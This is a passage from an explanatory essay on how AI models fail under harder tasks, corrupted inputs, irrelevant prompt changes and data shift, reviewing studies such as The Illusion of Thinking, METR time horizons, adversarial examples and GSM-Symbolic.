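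A classifier has to choose one label, so it can't give the partial answer Marr had in mind, but a model that describes pictures in words could. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models (2026)* gives an example with LLaVA, a language model connected to an image-processing network. LLaVA describes a picture of a vase of flowers on a table at increasing levels of glass blur, which imitates frosted glass. With an image-processing network called FARE, it mentions the table, vase and flowers at level 1, and only the table and vase at level 2. This is graceful degradation, since the description loses a detail but remains true. At level 3 it wrongly describes a room with a window, and at level 4 a window with a view of trees, in sentences as fluent as the correct ones. With the paper's own image-processing network, the model still describes the vase and flowers at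 level 3, so the point of failure depends on how that component was trained.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests vision-language models on many such corruptions and finds that a corruption's severity is a poor guide to how much it lowers accuracy. On MMBench, a set of questions about images, mild glass blur lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points, and mild solarising, which inverts the bright parts of a picture, lowered it by 5.6 points. Both lowered accuracy more than some severe corruptions of other types. Accuracy could still fall smoothly within each type, as Lohn found for older networks, but across types it does not fall in proportion to how bad the picture looks to a person. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

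Even a truly gradual decline has a drawback, because people may not notice it. Suppose a model normally gets 95% of its answers right and an inspector checks 100 of them every week. If fog or a dirty lens lowers its accuracy to 92%, the inspector should expect eight errors instead of five, a difference that could easily be chance. If accuracy drops to 30%, there will be about 70 errors, and somebody will probably switch the model off that week. The model with the smaller drop might stay in use for months and make more mistakes in total than the one that was switched off.

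## Does performance collapse when tasks get harder?

A task can also get harder because it needs more steps, and the evidence for a cliff looks stronger here than with blur and fog, which make the input harder to read without changing the task. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the reasoning models of the time, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, reliably solved small versions of some puzzles but never solved large ones.

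Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four puzzles that they could enlarge one piece at a time.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
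| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks into a given pattern | roughly proportional to n |

A simulator checked every move, and an answer counted as correct only if all its moves were legal and it reached the goal. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt.

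Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that answer without a long chain of thought. On the smallest puzzles, the plain versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on the largest ones every model scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

Two further results made the collapse look like a failure of reasoning. The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse the chains became shorter, although most of the token budget was unused. When the prompt included the full algorithm, so the models only had to follow it, they still failed at about the same puzzle size.

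### Objections and reruns

The best-known reply is Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote. Its most damaging point is that the models had scored zero on some river crossings that have no solution, since a boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues then dropped those cases, but replied that most models already failed with three pairs.

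Lawsen also blamed output length limits. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need some 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, which is over the limit. The limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the whole solution takes about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models deliberately cut long answers short, citing one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that on eight disks the first failure typically came around move 40 of 255, which looks more like a mistake than deliberate shortening.

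Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they almost always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues objected that such programs are probably in the training data and don't show whether a model can carry out the steps itself. Writing the program requires a model to know the method, but not to produce 32,767 moves without an error, as writing out the solution does.

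Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They removed the length problem by asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, with each request starting from the position reached so far. The model still struggled when the puzzle had about eight disks or more.

The river crossings turned out very differently. When given only solvable versions, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but it often failed with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger boat allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the steps repeat, while the smaller boat requires the solver to search for a sequence that works. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, so a plot of accuracy against it would not show a knowledge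 cliff.

### How steady errors produce a cliff

If a model gets each step right with probability p, makes its errors independently and never corrects them, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes 500 steps 61% of the time.

This curve has no threshold. Each extra step removes the same fraction of the remaining successes, so in percentage points the decline is steepest at the start. But each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, which makes the same decline look like a plateau and a cliff:

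| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99% per move | Solved at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth shifts the whole curve by just over three disks, so anyone looking only at the number of disks could mistake this large improvement for a small one.

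All-or-nothing scoring contributes to the effect. With eight disks, the less accurate model in the table gets 99% of its moves right but solves only 8% of the puzzles. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made a similar argument about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. On arithmetic problems, the share of completely correct answers jumped with model size, but a score that gave credit for partly correct answers rose smoothly. All-or-nothing scoring is the right choice for someone who needs the whole task done, but it cannot show whether the underlying skill changed abruptly.

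Some of the Apple results fit a constant error rate per move well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and essentially none with nine disks. Adding the ninth disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which at a constant error rate squares the chance of success, to about 3%. At that rate, a couple of dozen attempts could easily produce no successes.

Other results fit a constant error rate per move less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 moves with 10 disks before its first mistake, but fewer than 50 with 12. If the error rate were constant, the number of disks would not affect how far it got.

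### Do the errors stay steady?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution without any planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, the prompt named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still error-free.

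They also turned the compounding formula around to give the number of steps a model can complete with a chosen chance of success, s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If steps succeed independently and any error fails the task, a model has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task at 99% accuracy per step, and a 693-step task at 99.9%. That gain of less than one percentage point might look negligible on a test of short questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

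Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. When they made every earlier total correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text alone lowered accuracy somewhat. When they inserted wrong totals, accuracy fell further with each increase in the number of errors. They call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

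Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but reasoning models did not show it. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in one turn. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100.

A model can also become more likely to make errors without having made an earlier mistake. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple sums in which each result feeds into the next. The model attempted each of 100 chains eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48, with the same first 24 steps. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a longer one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of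 numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger gap between 48 and 96 steps.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and presented the remaining steps as a new task, the model's error rate fell back to the level of a short chain. Splitting a long task can therefore help, as long as someone or something can check the intermediate result.

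Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, returned to the Tower of Hanoi. They used 10 disks, supplied an explicit rule for every move, and varied only the number of moves they asked for. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed on long sequences, although they only had to apply the rule.

The formula pⁿ fitted these results poorly. Raju and Netrapalli propose that small errors build up in a model's attention mechanism, which determines how much weight each piece of earlier text receives. The output changes only when the accumulated error passes a threshold. In a simple case, their formula for accuracy on a task of length c is

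accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where r is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. The table compares this with steady errors, using an invented r of 0.0001 and a steady error rate that gives the same accuracy at 100 steps.

| Steps | Accumulating noise | Steady errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

With accumulating noise, performance stays flatter at first and then falls more steeply, which is closer to a real cliff. The full formula fitted almost every case in about 200,000 prompts covering eight tasks. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The good fit elsewhere supports the shape of the curve, but it is only weak evidence for the explanation, since other mechanisms could produce a similar shape.

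### Collapse without code in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the four Apple puzzles with the leading models of late 2026, so the thresholds of seven or eight disks describe earlier models and may not hold for current ones. The closest recent test is in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026). A model has to reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time. At each step, it receives the correct earlier terms and 32 new examples, and must pick the next term from 220 possibilities. This requires removing the effect of the known terms from each example, which takes more work as the formula gets longer.

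| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

(Server errors caused four of GPT-5.6 Sol's six failures in the last row.)

A constant error rate per calculation might be enough to explain the collapse. About half of the known terms affect any given example, so 15 terms require roughly 240 small calculations and 127 terms require roughly 2,000. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in six of 10 attempts with 15 terms, which implies an error rate of about 0.2% per calculation if the rate is constant. At that rate, it should succeed about 1% of the time with 127 terms, and it actually succeeded 3% of the time. This is only a rough check, because 10 attempts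 are very few and a single mistake may not make the answer wrong.

The advantage of code came from running it. Koplow and colleagues let two small Qwen models solve one step with a program, left the program in view, and then asked them for the next step without letting them run code. Accuracy fell to nearly zero, even with three chances to revise. A strong 2026 model can therefore still fail at a long exact calculation if it has to work in text, but it is barely affected if it can run code.

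### Time horizons

Most work is not a puzzle with a known number of moves. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method as applied to 228 tasks, mostly in software. Several engineers attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks there were too few valid times, so METR used an expert's value instead. AI agents then attempt each task repeatedly, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

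ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which p is 50%.

The success rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study of March 2025, declined gradually as tasks got longer. The model had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Its odds of success therefore roughly halved each time the task length doubled, from 4 to 1 at 15 minutes to 2 to 1 at half an hour and even odds at an hour. The same curve gives a success rate of about 20% at four hours.

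*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks by November 2026. It estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the original study. The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that varying the assumptions about human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

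Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, connected METR's curves to compounding. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time (a constant hazard rate), its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

success rate = 0.5^(t / h)

where h is the 50% horizon. An agent that succeeds half the time on one day's work then succeeds a quarter of the time on two days' work. Ord found that this curve fitted the 2025 data about as well as METR's, and suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can ruin the whole.

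Under this model, a 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. The model also predicts that an 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that it is four to six times shorter. Measured success rates therefore fall even more gradually with task length than a constant error rate would imply. Zhao reports that by 2026 Ord had concluded that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on.

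### What the average curve hides

Zhao argues that METR's curve cannot support that conclusion because it combines tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the risk of failure per minute is constant within each task. Most failures on short tasks come from the hard half. The remaining successes on longer tasks come mostly from the easy half, so the average risk per minute appears to fall as tasks get longer. Zhao proves that a typical METR curve is equally compatible with risks that fall, stay level or rise within each task.

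An agent with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks might solve each task half the time, or always solve half of them and never the others. Nguyen and Fithian checked repeated attempts at the same task and found that 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures. If the fitted curve gave the true chance of success for every task, about 60% would have been. Real agents are therefore closer to the second case than the curve implies, so after an agent fails at a task, a retry is more likely to fail than the average success rate suggests.

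This resembles the earlier example of photographs in fog, where abrupt failures on single images produced a smooth average. But it does not show that each task has a cliff. An agent may fail a task every time because it lacks one skill, and it might also fail a shorter version that needs the same skill.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, whereas difficulty rises steadily at most other lengths. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

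### Which cliffs are real?

Failures on river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, were purely artefacts of the test. So was any failure on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle whose solution was too long to fit in the output. The failures on small, solvable crossings were real, but they reflect how hard the search is rather than how large the puzzle is.

The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks was also real, in that the models could not produce the solution. Compounding errors probably explain most of it, and measuring difficulty in disks instead of moves made it look more sudden. If errors also become more frequent in longer tasks, the drop would be steeper still. These explanations don't require the models to have lost the ability to reason at eight disks, and the success of models that wrote programs is good evidence that they had not.

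Compounding also seems to be the usual pattern in agents. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares three curve shapes on 10,664 runs of varying length. A geometric decline, in which each extra step removes the same share of the remaining successes, fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, accuracy followed a threshold or cliff shape, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length and then dropping. These eight are the best candidates for true thresholds. They resemble the plateau and cliff that Lenat and Feigenbaum described in expert systems, but only in shape. An expert system at the edge of its subject lacked the necessary rules, whereas these models could do the same task at a shorter length.

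*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that accuracy stayed stable and then dropped rapidly as problems moved up through levels of complexity. This is weaker evidence for a threshold, because compounding errors would produce much the same pattern if the number of steps rose quickly from level to level. Zhao recommends that benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints and include tasks of different lengths with the same opening steps. Testers could then see whether a model starts to fail at a particular point, makes errors at a steady rate, or does worse from the outset because the task is long.

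## Why can an irrelevant change alter the answer?

In Zhao's arithmetic test, Qwen3-8B made more mistakes on the same 24 sums when the prompt also listed the numbers for later ones. The extra numbers had no bearing on the first 24 results, so they should have made no difference. Researchers call this requirement invariance. If x is an input, f(x) is the system's answer, and t is any change that leaves the correct answer the same, then an invariant system satisfies

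f(t(x)) = f(x)

Invariance is not enough by itself, since a program that answers "drive" to every question has it. CORE-100 therefore also included edits that should reverse the answer. People can also disagree about which changes are irrelevant. Extra spaces are an easy case, but one reader may see a remark added to a maths problem as noise, while another sees it as a hint. Much of the dispute over language models is about such remarks.

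### Programs with a fixed vocabulary

Expert systems rarely failed in this way because they accepted so few inputs. MYCIN's rules could use only the clinical parameters on its list. A patient's shirt colour was not on the list, so the physician could not enter it and it could not affect the advice.

The way a physician entered a fact could still matter, because MYCIN let users attach a certainty to an answer. Two physicians with the same doubtful laboratory result might enter 0.2 and 0.3, and only the second entry would trigger the rules that depended on that result, because MYCIN's cut-off was 0.2.

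The fixed vocabulary that excluded the shirt also excluded relevant facts, such as the cholera patient's loss of fluid. Neural networks, by contrast, receive irrelevant details along with relevant ones. An image classifier receives every pixel and a language model receives every word, so each has to learn from examples what to ignore. Training removes an irrelevant detail's influence only if that reduces error on the training examples.

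### How tiny changes add up

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a photograph's pixels that would make a neural network mislabel it, and found changes too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Networks with a different design or different training data also mislabeled many of them, so the weakness was not specific to one network.

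Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy proposed a simple explanation in 2014. Suppose a network's score for a label is a weighted sum of its inputs, and an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker increases every input that has a positive weight and decreases every input that has a negative one. All the effects then point the same way, and the score rises by

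ε × Σ|wᵢ|

where wᵢ is the weight of input i. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, and each input changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the score rises by

(1/255) × 150,528 × 0.01 ≈ 5.9

If the score is the logarithm of the odds, this multiplies the odds by about 365, enough to raise a label's probability from 5% to 95%.

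Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each input moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the score typically shifts by only (1/255) × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.015, nearly 400 times less than if every change pushed the score in the same direction. A network can therefore decline gradually under random noise, as Lohn's classifiers did, and still fail on a much fainter change designed to fool it.

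Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave almost like them for small changes to the input. To test this, they worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase a network's error, then moved every pixel one small step in that direction. A network that had labelled one photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence labelled the altered version a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. This is good evidence that an attack needs no elaborate search, but it does not explain why training gives weight to such faint patterns.

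### Patterns people cannot see

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the faint patterns really do predict the label. They altered small photographs from ten categories imperceptibly, so that a trained network mistook each one for a randomly chosen category. They then relabelled each photograph with that category. To a person, the pictures simply looked mislabelled, with a dog marked "cat", for example.

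A new network trained on this collection correctly labelled about 63% of unaltered photographs, whereas guessing would have got 10%. Only the invisible alterations connected the training pictures with their labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in photographs of real cats.

On this account, the answer flips because the network learned successfully. It relies on a pattern that was informative in its training data, and an attacker has added that pattern to a picture where it is misleading. Such patterns are an extreme kind of shortcut. The account also explains why one altered picture fools several networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar patterns. It is compatible with the linear explanation, which describes how the effects of many such patterns add up.

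The usual defence is adversarial training, which generates altered images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the network has to give up some useful information in the process, which would explain why adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. On the same collection of small photographs, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under attack in 2024, compared with about 94% on unaltered images. In 2025, Javier Rando and colleagues wrote that progress had been slow even on this simplified problem. Researchers were still developing sturdier image-processing networks in 2026, including the one that helped LLaVA describe a blurred vase of flowers.

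### Colons, capitals and spaces

Language models can fail without an attacker. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, keeping the instructions and worked examples the same. A change might put "Passage" in capitals, replace the colon after it, or start a new line before "Answer". For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and measured the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best layout and the worst.

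The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. GPT-3.5 was tested on a larger set of layouts and had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. A good layout for one model was often a poor one for another. If LLaMA-2-13B and the larger LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that another layout would reverse their order by at least as much. A ranking based on a single layout can therefore be misleading. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the prompt also changed the rankings.

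Some of this sensitivity came from the way researchers marked the answers. In many multiple-choice tests, they compare the probabilities the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next word and take the highest as its answer, without reading what it writes. If a template leads the model to begin with a phrase such as "The correct option is", all four letters are unlikely next words, and comparing them is a poor guide to the answer it would write. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 templates on six benchmarks and had another language model judge whether each written answer was correct. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the probability method. The standard deviation was 28 points with that method and 0.5 points with the judge.

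Sclar and colleagues also ranked the options by probability, so the scoring may account for much of their largest spreads. They got even larger spreads when they checked whether the output began with the expected answer, but that method is just as rigid.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their evidence is convincing for average accuracy but weaker for individual answers. When people marked a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions got the same mark under all 12 templates, and only 52% did on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The remaining questions were marked right under some templates and wrong under others, although average accuracy hardly changed. However, an answer has many chances to change across 12 templates. The agreement statistic that Hua and colleagues report implies that any two templates would lead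 to different marks on at most about 9% of questions.

A change of wording can also affect how much a model reasons before it answers. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) gave 29 models maths problems with four wordings of a request for the answer alone. Models often write out their reasoning even when asked not to include it. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, average accuracy was 7 to 18 points higher, depending on the wording, than when the test forced an immediate answer. Some wordings evidently allow more reasoning than others. Rewording the request also changed which of two models gained more from step-by-step reasoning in 13.2% of pairs, so sensitivity to wording was still distorting comparisons between models in November 2026.

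Surrounding instructions can have a much larger effect. For example, a long interview-coaching prompt undid the benefit of Jo's STAR instructions. However, a model is supposed to take instructions into account.

The best results so far come from strong models that always reason before they answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight such models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Ku tested them with no system prompt, with a prompt describing an expert tutor and a method, and with an order to reply with only a letter. Under these three conditions, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 stayed between 97.8% and 98.0%. Statistical tests confirmed that any differences were smaller than 2 points for both models. Two small models scored around 60%, and their averages moved by no more than 1.5 points, but the data could not rule out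 a larger difference.

Scores this close to 100% leave little room for variation. If GPT-5 gets 1.2% of questions wrong with one prompt and 1.4% wrong with another, at most 2.6% of its answers can have changed between right and wrong. This limit does not apply to harder questions, where Hua and colleagues found the most disagreement. *The Wording Effect* (2026) proposes reporting the worst and best accuracy across equivalent wordings alongside the usual score, which would show how much wording affects accuracy on each benchmark.

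### Kiwis and spare numbers

Many people treated changes to school maths problems as a test of whether language models can reason at all. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The new numbers change the correct answer, but the model's accuracy should stay the same.

"GSM-Symbolic" includes math problems with an added clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

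| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. The results with new names and numbers are weak evidence for this. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points, so Phi-3.5-mini's drop could be chance. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, found no statistically significant difference for 21 of the 25 models, and one of the other four had improved. Mirzadeh and colleagues later acknowledged that the differences are not significant under the post's assumptions, but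 they defended their own assumptions.

The new problems also had harder arithmetic. In the template the paper prints, the original total of 62 toys becomes a number between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated that larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on that template by 4.5 points, compared with its overall drop of 5.9 points. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models, all small by current standards. They found a significant change in eight, and in four of these it disappeared once they accounted for the size of the numbers.

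Neither objection explains the results with irrelevant clauses, where the ICLR Blogposts analysis found that all 25 models did significantly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight worked solutions to the same problem, without the extra clause, in the prompt, but most of the models they report on improved little, if at all. Their explanation is that training problems usually contain only the information needed to solve them. A model trained on such problems can do well by turning every number into an operation.

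Two later studies are consistent with this. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) padded problems with harmless text and found that accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points, so extra length alone has little effect. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) examined the attention mechanism of a small Qwen reasoning model and found that it gave distracting text much more weight in the problems it got wrong. This would fit the distraction causing the errors, but a model might also return to the distracting text because it is already stuck.

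### Were the clauses really irrelevant?

People usually mention things for a reason, so a model that uses an added detail may be making a reasonable guess about what the questioner wants. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a forum post from March 2026, tested this explanation. Apple had not released the original clauses, so the post used new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of these to be truly irrelevant. One rejected clause said that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total. One that passed mentioned unpaid leave in a month that the question was not about.

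With all 945 clauses, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. With the 117 that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from no loss. The same GPT-4o model had lost more than 30 points in 2024, so the smaller loss here is due to the choice of clauses rather than two years of progress.

A sample of 117 problems cannot rule out a loss of a few points, but it does rule out a loss near 30. The larger concern is that a language model sorted the clauses and may have rejected those that mislead language models, whether or not a person would find them ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.6 also sorted the clauses and passed 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. The losses were still indistinguishable from zero, though human judges would provide better evidence.

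Some of the 2024 failures were plainly mistakes. In one problem, models left the smaller kiwis out of a count of kiwis. In another, o1-preview had to work out what someone should pay now, and it took 10% off because prices had been lower the year before. The original drops in accuracy probably came from a mixture of such errors and defensible readings, and nobody outside Apple can work out the proportions without the original clauses.

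The effect is easier to find in smaller models. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting clauses to maths problems in Bengali. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set, and models trained for reasoning still lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points. The most harmful clauses gave quantities belonging to another person or thing in the story. Ambiguity is less likely to explain those errors, because the question is about someone or something else. The reasoning models were more robust than the standard ones, but used about five times as many tokens per problem.

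### The sentence about cats

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for sentences that would cause errors when added to any maths problem. They had a language model alter each problem up to 20 times, until DeepSeek V3 got it wrong. This worked for 574 of 1,618 problems, and DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, also got 114 of the altered problems wrong. After checking by hand which alterations had kept the problem's meaning, they chose three additions for further tests: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

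They tried these on 225 new problems. R1's normal error rate was 1.5%, and the combined rate for the three additions was 4.5%, which is the source of the claim that they triple the chance of an error. But the combined rate counts a problem as failed if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer. Three independent attempts with no added sentence, each with a 1.5% chance of error, would include at least one error in

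1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4%

of problems. Unless the normal rate also allowed for several attempts, most of the tripling could come from the way they counted.

The figures for single additions avoid this problem. R1's error rate was multiplied by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If these figures follow the order in which the paper lists the additions, the sentence about cats had no effect on R1 and raised a smaller model's error rate by about a quarter. According to the paper's summary, though, that sentence more than doubles the chance of an error. The same order would also mean that R1's error rate rose most with the suggestion that the answer might be around 175. Of the three additions, that one is the closest to being relevant, because it seems to offer a hint.

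The additions also made some answers longer. In 28% of cases, R1's response was more than 1.5 times as long as its response to the original problem. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, but anyone charged by the token would pay more for the longer response, even when the answer was right.

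## How much accuracy is lost on data from a new source?

Moving a medical model to another hospital changes the patients, the equipment and the record-keeping all at once, whereas adding a sentence about cats to a maths problem changes only one thing. Testers usually report the combined effect of a move as a single drop in accuracy, but how much of it a model could have avoided depends on what changed.

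### Three kinds of shift

The probability that an input X and an answer Y occur together breaks down in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability of the answer given the input, and P(X | Y) is the probability of the input given the answer.

Covariate shift, as in the earlier example of the dog in a raincoat, changes P(X) but not P(Y | X). In principle, a model can stay accurate under this shift if the relation it learned also holds for the new inputs.

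Label shift changes the base rates, P(Y), but not P(X | Y). Suppose 80% of people with flu have both a cough and a fever, compared with 20% of a clinic's other patients. If half the patients have flu in winter and 5% have it in summer, the chance that someone with both symptoms has flu is

winter: 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 80%

summer: 0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

A model trained in winter would still give 80% in July. Anyone who knows the new base rate can use the same formula to correct its estimates.

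Concept shift changes P(Y | X), even if the base rates stay the same. A price that was normal for a two-bedroom flat in 2006 may be a bargain in 2026. A model given the same description of the flat in both years can't be right both times, so it needs either the date as an extra input or new training examples.

Real shifts often combine several kinds of change. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) used photographs from wildlife cameras, where a new camera brings a different angle, background and lighting. One test changed the cameras, and another also changed how common each species was.

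### Rebuilding ImageNet

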